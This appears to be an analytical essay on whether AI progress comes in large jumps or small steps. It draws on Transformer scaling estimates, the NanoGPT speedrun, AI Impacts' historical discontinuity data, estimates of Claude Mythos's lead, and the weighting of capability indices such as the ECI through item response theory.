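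They could account for a total gain of 3,360 times at the 2023 scale. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer contributed 72% of this gain. Another 16%, a factor of 3.7, came from making models smaller and training them on more text, following a 2022 correction known as Chinchilla scaling. All the remaining innovations contributed a factor of 2.6, or 12%. By this measure, progress in language models has been extremely lumpy.

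These shares depend heavily on extrapolation. None of the models in the experiments had more than 30 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while leading models in 2023 had many billions. When the researchers varied the estimated difference in scaling between LSTMs and Transformers by 25% in either direction, the two big innovations still accounted for most of the gain. Their list of innovations is also incomplete. An earlier estimate put the total gain at 22,000-fold, and if small innovations made up the whole difference, the Transformer's share would fall to 59%.

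The result also depends on what counts as one advance. Gundlach and colleagues treat the switch from LSTMs to Transformers as a single step, but the Transformer's designers combined several techniques that other researchers had already published, including attention, which lets a network pick out the relevant words in a text. An analyst who credited each technique separately would find progress less concentrated in a few large steps.

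A large share in this account doesn't imply a sudden jump. Developers could not have achieved a 352-fold saving in 2017, because nobody was training models at the scale where the Transformer saves that much. The saving grew gradually over the following years as they spent more on computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this pattern, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training computation. In that model, even a sudden leap in algorithms would not raise AI capabilities by much until computing power increased too.

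Small advances can also add up to a large jump. A commenter on Hanson's post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, which depended on many small improvements. None produced any explosive yield alone, but together they raised the yield from zero to 22 kilotons.

The Transformer partly supports each side of the foom debate. It was a general change in architecture that outweighed years of detailed improvements, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. But Google published it, competitors adopted it, and Google didn't gain a lasting lead over the rest of the world. Hanson expected the benefits of large innovations to spread in this way.

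### Earlier algorithms

Large steps were common in computing long before language models. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one kind of problem, such as sorting a list. Just under half the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone had found a way to avoid a calculation that grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

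Improvements were large but rare, averaging 1.44 per family after the first algorithm. One problem, which arises in genetics and other fields, is to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum. On a list of a million items, a single new algorithm was a million times as fast as brute force. Sherry and Thompson don't report what share of progress came from the largest step in each family, but we can work out a minimum from their counts. There were about 163 improvements in all, and slightly more than half the families clearly improved. That is fewer than three improvements per improving family, so the largest must have contributed at least a third of a family's gain on average.

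As with the Transformer, the size of a step depended on the size of the problem. Better algorithms for nearest-neighbour search, which finds the item in a collection most similar to a given one, brought a gain of 15 times for 100 items and about 4 million times for 100 million.

However, the study's definition of an improvement favours large steps. Sherry and Thompson counted a new algorithm only if it changed how the worst-case running time grows with the size of the problem. Their data would exclude a 20% speedup to an existing algorithm, even if a hundred programmers each made one.

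Measured progress in working software looks smoother. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes Katja Grace's 2013 survey of progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She found that improvements tended to be small and formed a fairly smooth curve over several years.

These studies support Hanson in that they show large steps are nothing new in computing, so the Transformer alone doesn't make the present boom exceptional. But they also weaken his case, because lumpiness varied enormously between families of algorithms, which is close to the evidence he asked for when he dismissed the rank objection.

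### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of small improvements to AI training comes from a competition called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants race to train a small language model (about 124 million parameters) on eight Nvidia H100 chips until it predicts a fixed set of web text to a fixed level of accuracy. They publish their code, so others can build on it.

METR (2026) examined the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), the competition's log, lists the early record times. The table shows the five largest steps among the first 21 records and each one's share of the 31-fold speedup.

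| Record | Main changes | Minutes before | Minutes after | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Four changes to the network's design and starting values | 22.3 | 15.2 | 11% |
| 2 | Better training settings and encoding of word order | 45 | 31.4 | 10% |
| 12 | FlexAttention, a newly released software tool | 7.2 | 5.03 | 10% |
| 9 | Extra connections between layers, and other changes | 10.8 | 8.2 | 8% |
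| 3 | Muon, a new method of adjusting the network | 31.4 | 24.9 | 7% |

No single step came close to dominating, but these five contributed nearly half the gain. The seven largest early steps, 9% of all the steps, contributed 54%. If gains were distributed the way Radicchi and colleagues found citations to be, the top 9% of steps would contribute about 43%, so progress in the speedrun was somewhat more concentrated than citations are. Some of this concentration comes from how contestants submit their work. Record 5 combined several changes, and would count as several smaller steps if its contributors had submitted them one by one.

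Later steps were much smaller. A later copy of *Modded-NanoGPT* shows that none of records 22 to 41 cut the time by more than 4%. Progress continued because contestants found so many small improvements. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025 and then fell to two minutes and 20 seconds.

METR also used the AI model Claude to help classify each record by how original its main idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as changing a setting or adapting a known method, produced a 21-fold speedup, and deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of 1.5. Because speedups multiply, the shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, where shallow and moderate ideas account for about 89% of the total gain. Ideas that contestants took unchanged from papers or software libraries produced a 6.7-fold speedup,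 compared with 3.0-fold for ideas they adapted and 1.6-fold for ideas they invented.

These classifications involve judgement, and an idea's importance may not be visible in the speedrun. METR rated Muon a breakthrough because the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it. In the speedrun, Muon contributed less than FlexAttention, which a contestant simply switched to when it became available.

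The speedrun can't show whether AI research as a whole advances in small steps, because its rules exclude many ways to make a large one. Contestants must use the same training data and a model of about the same size, so an architecture that was better only at large scales would lose. Gundlach later analysed the records in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* and found no innovation whose benefits clearly grew with scale. The speedrun's advances therefore resemble the small innovations to which Gundlach and colleagues attributed 12% of progress, and provide little evidence about the 72% that came from the Transformer.

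It also leaves out failed attempts. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's later interviews with two of the most active contestants. They estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed.

AI agents can now do some of this work. By April 2026, four records credited an AI system alongside a human contestant, and METR rated all four ideas shallow or moderate. It added that they were much like recent human contributions, so four cases were too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger trial that May, on a separate track that counts training steps instead of minutes. In two weeks, two agents carried out about 10,000 training runs, and both beat the best human result. The better one needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the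 human record of 2,990. If agents mainly make such small improvements easier to find, AI progress will speed up without depending more on large steps.

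## Jumps measured in years of earlier progress

A large advance doesn't always appear as a jump on a chart. The Transformer's benefits, for example, grew gradually as developers spent more on computing. To learn how often technologies do jump, AI Impacts spent 2015 to 2020 collecting historical records on subjects ranging from pyramid heights to chess ratings. It looked for discontinuities, which are single advances that put a metric well above its earlier trend. It measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate, so it could compare advances in ships, bombs and chess programs.

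### Calculating a discontinuity

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how to measure a jump in years of earlier progress. A researcher chooses a metric and lists its record values by date. For each new record, the researcher decides whether the earlier records look more like a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculates their average rate of progress. Dividing the new gain by that rate gives the number of years the old trend would have needed. The researcher then subtracts the years that actually passed since the previous record.

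If a metric has been growing in a straight line at r units a year, and a new record adds g units after t years, the discontinuity is g/r − t years. In AI Impacts' example, a metric stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but they took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

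For an exponential trend, the researcher counts doublings or halvings instead of units. Suppose a price that has been halving every two years falls sixteenfold in one year. That is four halvings, or eight years of progress at the earlier rate. One year of that progress was expected, so the discontinuity is seven years.

Because of the subtraction, a metric that stands still for a century and then catches up all at once doesn't count as discontinuous. A steady trend doesn't either, however steep it is. If AI systems became ten times as good every year on some metric, each annual record would represent one year of progress, and the discontinuity would be 1 − 1 = 0. The method detects only departures from the past rate, so it would miss this progress even though people might find every new system astonishing.

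AI Impacts called a discontinuity "substantial" if it equaled at least 10 years of earlier progress and "large" if it equaled at least 100. A researcher also judged whether each one was "robust", meaning a clear break from a well-established trend. Many were not, because the earlier data were so thin or erratic that a new point far from the trend was to be expected.

### What the search found

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty of them had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. Ten events caused robust discontinuities of more than a century, and another 53 caused smaller or less robust ones. The table shows some of the largest, along with trends that had small jumps or none.

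| Metric | Event | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive energy per unit of weight | First nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 years |
| Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | First telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 years |
| Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | First non-stop flight, 1919 | 351 years |
| Altitude reached by man-made means | Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 years |
| Highest temperature of a superconductor | YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | 140 years |
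| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 19 years |
| Rating of the best chess program, 1984–2018 | None | None over 10 years |
| Energy of particle accelerators | None | None over 10 years |

For the same weight, chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

The telegraph's jump was on a much narrower metric. In 1858 the fastest ships took more than a week to carry a message from New York to London. The first cable sent a 98-word message in 16 hours. At that speed, a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable stopped working after about a month.

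Some famous inventions caused no jump. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in US deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep-learning boom by winning a 2012 image-recognition contest, was less than ten years ahead of trend. However, AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with.

On average, a trend had one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years. Such jumps made up only 1.4% of new records but 14% of total progress. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps. It gathered about 90 suggestions from Facebook, Quora, personal contacts, a public bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs, then pursued the ones with usable data. It calls the results a "loose upper bound" on how often discontinuities occur in similar trends.

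### Should AI be an exception?

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, is more likely than other technologies to arrive with a jump. The researchers found no convincing reason to think a large discontinuity was more likely for AGI than what they called the "extremely low base rate". At the time, they had verified only about five discontinuities equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. The full investigation found 20 robust ones, so "extremely low" now looks like an overstatement, even allowing for the way they chose their cases.

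One argument for a jump is based on human evolution. Human brains are fairly similar to those of other apes, yet humans build spacecraft, so a small improvement in AI might also bring a huge gain in ability. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting apes for their skill at science or engineering. AI companies do aim for useful abilities, so they should find any easy improvement early rather than by chance after millions of years.

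Another argument for expecting a jump is that once a company has one human-level AI system, it can quickly run many copies. AI Impacts points out that the same is true of all software, and that new copies usually replace something only slightly worse. This is a good answer if a slightly worse system is already in wide use. Otherwise, a jump has already happened, and copying would magnify its effects.

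A third argument is that AI could speed up its own improvement, and the reply to it is weaker. AI Impacts says that feedback loops are common but rarely go fast enough or far enough to dominate. It adds that quantitative models pointing to very fast growth would strengthen the argument. Researchers have since built models in which such growth is possible, including the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. But such growth might not produce a discontinuity, because each step could be only a little faster than the one before.

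### How a jump can depend on the metric

Gradual improvements in aircraft range and speed caused a sudden jump in 1919 in how fast a military payload could cross the Atlantic, equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Planes could not cross nonstop until their range reached about 1,600 miles, and by then they were around four times as fast as the best ocean liners. The airspeed record itself had no discontinuity of more than ten years until 1956.

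AI could cross similar thresholds. A program that becomes a little more reliable every month may be useless to an employer until it can finish a job unsupervised, and then suddenly become very useful. Its sales would then jump, even though its error rate had fallen smoothly.

Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar. Its evidence on cost was weak. Which metric matters depends on the question, since a general with one bomber would care about weight and a mining company would care about cost.

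### Trend shapes and missing data

The size of a discontinuity also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. Suppose the metric in AI Impacts' example had grown from 400 to 600 units over the century before the new invention. The rise to 800 is a discontinuity of 95 years if the researcher draws a straight line through those two points, but 66 years if the researcher draws an exponential curve.

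The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, is a more extreme case. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts lacked a long record for ships in general, so it used the largest Royal Navy warships as a stand-in and found that the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend.

However, a hyperbola, which becomes ever steeper, fits the warships' growth better. Measured against this curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, and all 17 smaller jumps in warship size disappear. But the curve reaches infinity around the late 1860s, so growth could not have followed it for much longer. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

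Missing records can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. AI Impacts estimated that Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which removed seeds from cotton, was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 appeared to be more than a thousand years ahead, but the researchers suspected that they didn't know about the machines in between.

### Jumps caused by sudden spending

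The Paris Gun could fire a shell about 25 miles into the air. Germany built it during the First World War to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and accepted a small payload and poor accuracy to get that range. Engineers may have been able to build such a gun years earlier but had no reason to. The atomic bomb required a discovery in physics, but it arrived when it did because the US government spent about $23 billion, in 2018 dollars, on the Manhattan Project.

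Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects fairly gradual progress, explains AlphaGo in a similar way. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, reports his view that too few people had been interested in AI to build the intermediate systems that would have come before it. He expected far fewer such surprises once companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, because someone would already have built a slightly worse version of almost anything valuable.

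Investment has since reached that level, which makes a jump like AlphaGo's less likely on popular metrics. One could still happen on a metric that few companies have tried to improve. A single company could also produce a jump by spending much more than its rivals on one model, though that jump would mainly reflect its budget.

### Smooth lines drawn afterwards

Yudkowsky thought Christiano's smooth trends were often visible only in hindsight. He said that even as the world ended, there might be "smooth trendlines underneath it that somebody could look back and point out".

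The essay illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The discontinuity in IQ is zero both times, but an observer who didn't know where the important threshold lay would be unprepared for the second rise.

In the debate over GPT-3, the commenter Matthew Barnett noted that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on the Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a model predicts text. The blogger Gwern answered that nobody could have predicted GPT-3's new abilities from those scores. He argued similarly that someone could show AlphaGo continuing the trend in earlier Go programs' ratings, even though the method behind those programs had stalled before AlphaGo arrived.

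Christiano offered to forecast AI's revenue, the jobs it does or its scores on any current test, and he invited Yudkowsky to propose other metrics if those were the wrong ones. This is a fair response, but it only partly answers the objection. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep AI from having much effect on the economy until very late, so he and Christiano could agree about next year's revenue and still disagree about the danger.

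Yudkowsky is right that a smooth trend found afterwards proves little, because with dozens of metrics to choose from, at least one will probably be smooth. But choosing a metric in hindsight can just as easily produce a jump. AI Impacts often chose its metrics after someone had suggested that a technology leapt ahead, which makes it easier to find a metric that shows a jump even if others don't. The best way to avoid both problems is to choose the metric before the advance happens.

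### Why ten years is a high bar for AI

AI Impacts illustrated its definition with the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list. In 2007 the best program on the list was just over five years ahead of trend. The jump is easy to see on a chart, but it is about half the threshold for a substantial discontinuity in the later investigation.

Newer AI metrics rise so quickly that a ten-year jump is almost impossible. If METR's time horizon doubled every seven months, it would double about 17 times in ten years, an increase of roughly 145,000 times. If the best model could complete one-hour tasks, a ten-year jump would require its successor to complete tasks that take a person more than 70 years of full-time work.

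The first nuclear weapons were about 2,250 times as powerful, by weight, as the best chemical explosives, which AI Impacts would count as a jump of 7,000 years. An AI model that multiplied the previous time horizon record by the same amount would be about 11 doublings ahead, or six and a half years at the current rate, so AI Impacts would not count it as a substantial discontinuity.

The absence of ten-year jumps is therefore weak evidence that advances in AI have been small. Analysts can avoid this problem by reporting the multiple as well as the number of years. For recent AI models, they also need to measure jumps in months.

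### GPT-4's year at the top

GPT-4 is one candidate for a jump of this smaller size. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that GPT-4 led the ECI, Epoch's index of general capability, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

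A long lead does not necessarily mean there was a discontinuity. A model that is a year ahead of trend will lead for about a year if its rivals stay on trend, but a model that is only slightly ahead can lead for just as long if its rivals are slow. The Decoder gives both explanations for GPT-4's long lead, describing the model as an outlier at launch and noting that competition has since become much fiercer.

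Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. At the new rate, rivals would need a little over six months to close a gap that previously took a year. Faster progress therefore explains only part of why leads have become shorter since GPT-4, because no later model has led for even four months. The rest must come from smaller jumps, more competition or both.

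GPT-4's record is also a judgement made in hindsight, because Epoch did not create the index until 2025. The models of 2026 provide a fairer test because they came out after the index was created.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Analysts have described Claude Mythos Preview as a jump more often than any other recent model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI to estimate that the company had made between 6 and 8.6 months of progress in two months. AI Impacts would subtract the two months that passed, which gives a discontinuity of about 4 to 6.6 months.

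Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* converts Mythos's score into an expected time horizon and also finds six months of progress in two months. This adds little evidence, since he started from the same index.

Two analyses of cybersecurity tests gave conflicting results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen tests into one index and put Mythos about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, compared with 2 to 3 months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *How good is Mythos?* pooled cybersecurity evaluations differently, as an informal check, and got a median estimate of 0.75 months. It cited Mythos's CyberGym score of 83.1%, almost exactly on trend, as the strongest evidence against a large jump.

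The table compares these estimates with three others. The first two use the scores and baseline from Anterola and colleagues. The third uses a line that Anthropic fitted to its own leading models, which had been gaining 13.6 points a year. Mythos scored 5.8 points above that line.

| Metric | Compared with | Mythos ahead by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | Claude Opus 4.5 and the earlier rate | About 7 months |
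| Anthropic's version of the ECI | Claude Opus 4.6 and the earlier rate | About 5 months |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | Line fitted by Anthropic | About 5 months |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | Trend in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* | 4 to 6.6 months |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index | Trend since early 2025 | About 7 months |
| Pooled cybersecurity evaluations | Trend on each evaluation | 0.75 months |

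The four estimates from Anthropic's version of the ECI agree fairly well, but they compare Mythos only with earlier Anthropic models. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi describes Naam's attempt to convert the score to Epoch's public scale and compare it with every company's models. Naam found no acceleration in the field as a whole, though his figures showed Anthropic moving from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether that analysis was meaningful.

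If Naam is right, Mythos was a jump for Anthropic but not for AI as a whole. A company's rivals and safety staff need to know if its models have suddenly improved, while a forecaster predicting when AI will reach some level should use the best model from any company.

Anthropic may simply have trained a larger model than usual. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus, and suggests that later models could return to a slower pace once computing power is back on trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos, scored only about one point above Anthropic's earlier trend line, within the margin of error. This is consistent with Mythos's lead coming mainly from its size, though a smaller model can't show how the next large one will perform.

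## Combining many fields into one measure of progress

Most estimates of Mythos's lead are based on a single score that combines the results of many tests. Any such score needs weights, because AI improves faster in some fields than in others. The choice of weights can even determine whether overall progress has sped up or slowed down.

Suppose AI has been gaining 10 points a year on a test in each of two fields, A and B. Progress then doubles to 20 points a year in A and halves to 5 in B.

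| Weight of A | Weight of B | Overall rate before | Overall rate after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 10 | 15.5 | Speed-up |
| 50% | 50% | 10 | 12.5 | Speed-up |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 10 | 10 | No change |
| 30% | 70% | 10 | 9.5 | Slowdown |

With weights of 70% and 30%, for example, the later rate is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 5 = 15.5. The break-even weight for A is one third, so anyone who thinks A is more than half as important as B should conclude that progress has sped up. People who disagree about the exact weights can still use this break-even point.

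Even with equal weights, the average depends on how the designers scored each test. If B's designers had given twice as many points for the same answers, B's rate would have been 20 before and 10 after. The average of the two fields would then have been 15 in both periods, and the 25% speed-up in the second row would disappear.

### Where the weights could come from

Government statisticians have a similar problem when they combine thousands of prices into a consumer price index. They weight each price by how much households spend on that item, so rent counts for far more than salt. AI has no equally obvious weights. The table shows the main candidates.

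| Weights | Source of the weights | Users | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | None needed | Leaderboards that report average scores | Results depend on how designers score and divide the tests |
| Economic value | Spending, pay or number of jobs | Price indices; rare for AI | Weights shift as AI makes work cheaper |
| Rated importance | Expert judgement | Hanson's proposal | Experts disagree |
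| Statistical fit | How well each test separates AI models | ECI | A test can fit well without being important |

EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Indices* describes the same difficulty in social science. Researchers can measure narcissism with an established set of questions, but for many other concepts they have to choose both the indicators and how to combine them, as they do for general AI capability.

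Hanson told AI Impacts about a dataset in which people had rated, over 20 years, how automated about 800 kinds of US job were on a scale from one to five. An analyst could give these ratings economic weights, using each job's number of workers or their total pay. Hanson found that the features that predicted automation had hardly changed, and that changes in automation had almost no effect on employment or wages. He also said that most of this automation had nothing to do with AI research, so someone would need to separate AI's share before using the ratings to measure AI progress.

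Economic weights also shift when AI succeeds. If AI made translation 90% cheaper and customers bought three times as much of it, total spending on translation would fall by 70%. An index based on current spending would then give translation less weight because AI had become so good at it, while one based on the old spending would keep counting translation as if it were still expensive. Price statisticians face the same choice whenever a product becomes much cheaper, and neither method is entirely correct.

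### Item response theory

The ECI's weights come from a method based on item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who have answered different questions. In this theory, each test-taker has an ability, θ, and each question has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

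The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The table shows how this chance changes for two questions with different discrimination.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success if a = 1 | Chance of success if a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| −1 | 27% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% |

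Nobody can observe these three quantities directly, so a computer starts with guesses for all of them and adjusts the guesses until the formula's predictions match the actual results as closely as possible.

If every AI model takes the same test, item response theory adds little to an ordinary average. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, used a simpler version which assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally well, and it ranked language models exactly as their average scores did. Item response theory is more useful when models have taken different tests, as models released years apart usually have.

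Discrimination also works as a weight. Once the questions' parameters are known, a test-taker's estimated ability depends on the total discrimination of the questions it answered correctly, so a correct answer to a question with a = 3 counts three times as much as one with a = 1. This weight reflects how closely success on the question correlates with success on the others. A test of a valuable skill would get little weight if models' scores on it had little to do with their scores on other tests.

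### Joining tests from different years

Epoch AI applies the formula to whole tests, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the test is σ(α(C − D)). The paper fits this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The estimated capabilities rose over time, even though the formula contains no release dates and so doesn't assume that newer models are better.

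Models that have taken more than one test let researchers put all the tests on one scale. Suppose a 2022 model scores 10% on an easy test and a 2024 model scores 90%. If the test has a slope of 1, the two models are 4.4 units apart under the formula. Suppose also that the 2024 model scores 10% on a harder test with the same slope, and a 2026 model scores 90%. These two are also 4.4 units apart, so the 2026 model is 8.8 units above the 2022 model, even though the two never took the same test. The formula also predicts that the 2022 model would have scored about 0.1% on the harder test.

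Epoch AI calls this "stitching". Price statisticians do something similar when a new phone replaces an old one in their basket of goods. They can record both prices in the same month, track the old phone's price up to that month and track the new phone's price afterwards. Even if the new phone costs twice as much, the index doesn't jump, because it uses only the changes in each phone's price.

Without such a link, replacing a test can make progress look like decline. The table shows scores on three maths tests that Epoch AI published with an early version of the ECI. GSM8K has school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME has competition problems, and FrontierMath has much harder problems.

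| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (February 2023) | 11% | – | – | 96 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – | 126 |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 91% | 7% | – | 126 |
| o3-mini, high effort (January 2025) | – | 77% | 11% | 140 |
| GPT-5, medium effort (August 2025) | – | 87% | 25% | 150 |

If Epoch AI had reported only the best score on its newest test, the figure would have fallen from 92% to 25% in two and a half years. Over the same period, the ECI rose by 24 points.

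Some links between tests are stronger than others. In the same data, about 40 model versions took both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, but only five took both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. Those five scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. The competition problems are clearly much harder, but these scores are too close to the ends of the scale to give a good estimate of how much harder. The ECI therefore relies on its other tests to connect the models of 2023 with those of 2025.

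The scale is arbitrary, since adding 100 to every capability and difficulty score would not change the predictions. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

### Can one number describe AI ability?

Stitching assumes that every test measures the same ability. If the models that link two tests are specialists, the estimated difficulties will be wrong. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If only Claude models had taken both tests, GeoBench would have looked harder than it is, and any Gemini model that did well on it would have received too high a score.

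Even so, a single number predicts results fairly well. On tests with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. Capability also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. For the 18 individual tests with enough data to compare, capability explained a median of 62% of the variation. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, so the choice of weights makes less difference than it would if skills were unrelated.

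A single scale is harder to justify when it includes people as well as AI models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, points out that most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles but little better than chance on doctoral-level science questions. Many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single scale gives each task one level of difficulty, so it can't represent both patterns.

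The Lab therefore estimated four abilities for each test-taker, which it named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", the skill of answering older question sets. Each test weights the four differently. This version was much better than the single scale at predicting scores that the researchers had left out of the fit. At the end of August 2026, the best models were above every group of people on scientific knowledge, but experts were still ahead on fluid intelligence.

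It also needed more assumptions, such as that new releases in a model family usually improve on earlier ones, because the data were sparse. The average test-taker had results on only about six tests, and just 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test had a result. Without the extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. Even with them, four of the ten runs placed some of the human groups differently from the rest. Anyone who wants a single measure of progress must still choose how to weight the four scores.

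The choice of tests can change the ranking even among the leading models. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's Astra an ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. On software engineering tests alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167, so a buyer who wants a programming assistant would rank them in the opposite order.

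### When tests wear out

According to Epoch AI, tests tend to saturate within one to three years. Item response theory shows how quickly they become less informative as scores rise. The information a question provides about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. It is greatest when p is 50%, and falls to 36% of that maximum at 90% and 4% at 99%. A test on which every leading model scores 99% would therefore need about 25 times as many questions to separate them as well as one on which they score 50%.

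Designers can delay saturation by including questions of many different difficulties, but the test then measures each level of ability less precisely. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If they are all about equally hard, the test measures a narrow range of ability precisely. Varying their difficulty widely extends the range but leaves only a few useful questions at each level.

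Developers and researchers usually replace a saturated test with a harder one, on which most models at first score close to zero. Those scores give little evidence of how hard the test is, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that its method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. Later results can correct the estimate, but the correction may also change the scores of models that have already been released.

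Perfect scores are a further difficulty because, on the S-shaped curve, a score of 100% would require infinite ability. With a slope of 1, a model that scores 99% is 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, and one that scores 99.9% is 6.9 units above it. An analyst may have to replace 100% with a slightly lower score, but the formula doesn't determine what that score should be. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticises the latest version of the index on this point.

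Old tests can also drop out of use. The Lab found that the eight tests most closely tied to its "legacy QA" ability had last been run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, most of which already scored around 90%. People appear to be ahead of AI on this ability only because nobody has given the tests to the current leading models.

### Which fields the tests cover

A statistical method can only weight the tests it is given. Benchmarks, as researchers call standard tests, are "typically chosen by a community of researchers", according to the definition used in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, but acknowledges that its selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

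A field with more tests gets more weight, whether or not it is more important. If someone split one maths test into two similar halves and entered them separately, the method would give that test twice the weight, even though the questions and answers were the same. Mathematics and programming are easy to write tests for, because a computer can check the answers.

Programming and mathematics are also easy fields to train for, and for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up on four metrics. It found one on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths tests, all of which concentrate on those two fields. It found none on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

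This is a real example of the problem with fields A and B. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused recent training on conditions like WeirdML's. But it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before progress on the other metrics sped up, so it might have missed a change. The safer conclusion is that AI progress sped up in the fields developers were working on hardest. Whether it sped up overall depends partly on how much weight those fields deserve.

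Developers can also train for particular tests, which raises a model's scores more than its general ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that companies that publish their models' weights do this more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates how far their models are behind the best closed models. Developers may also report only their most flattering results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether good or bad.

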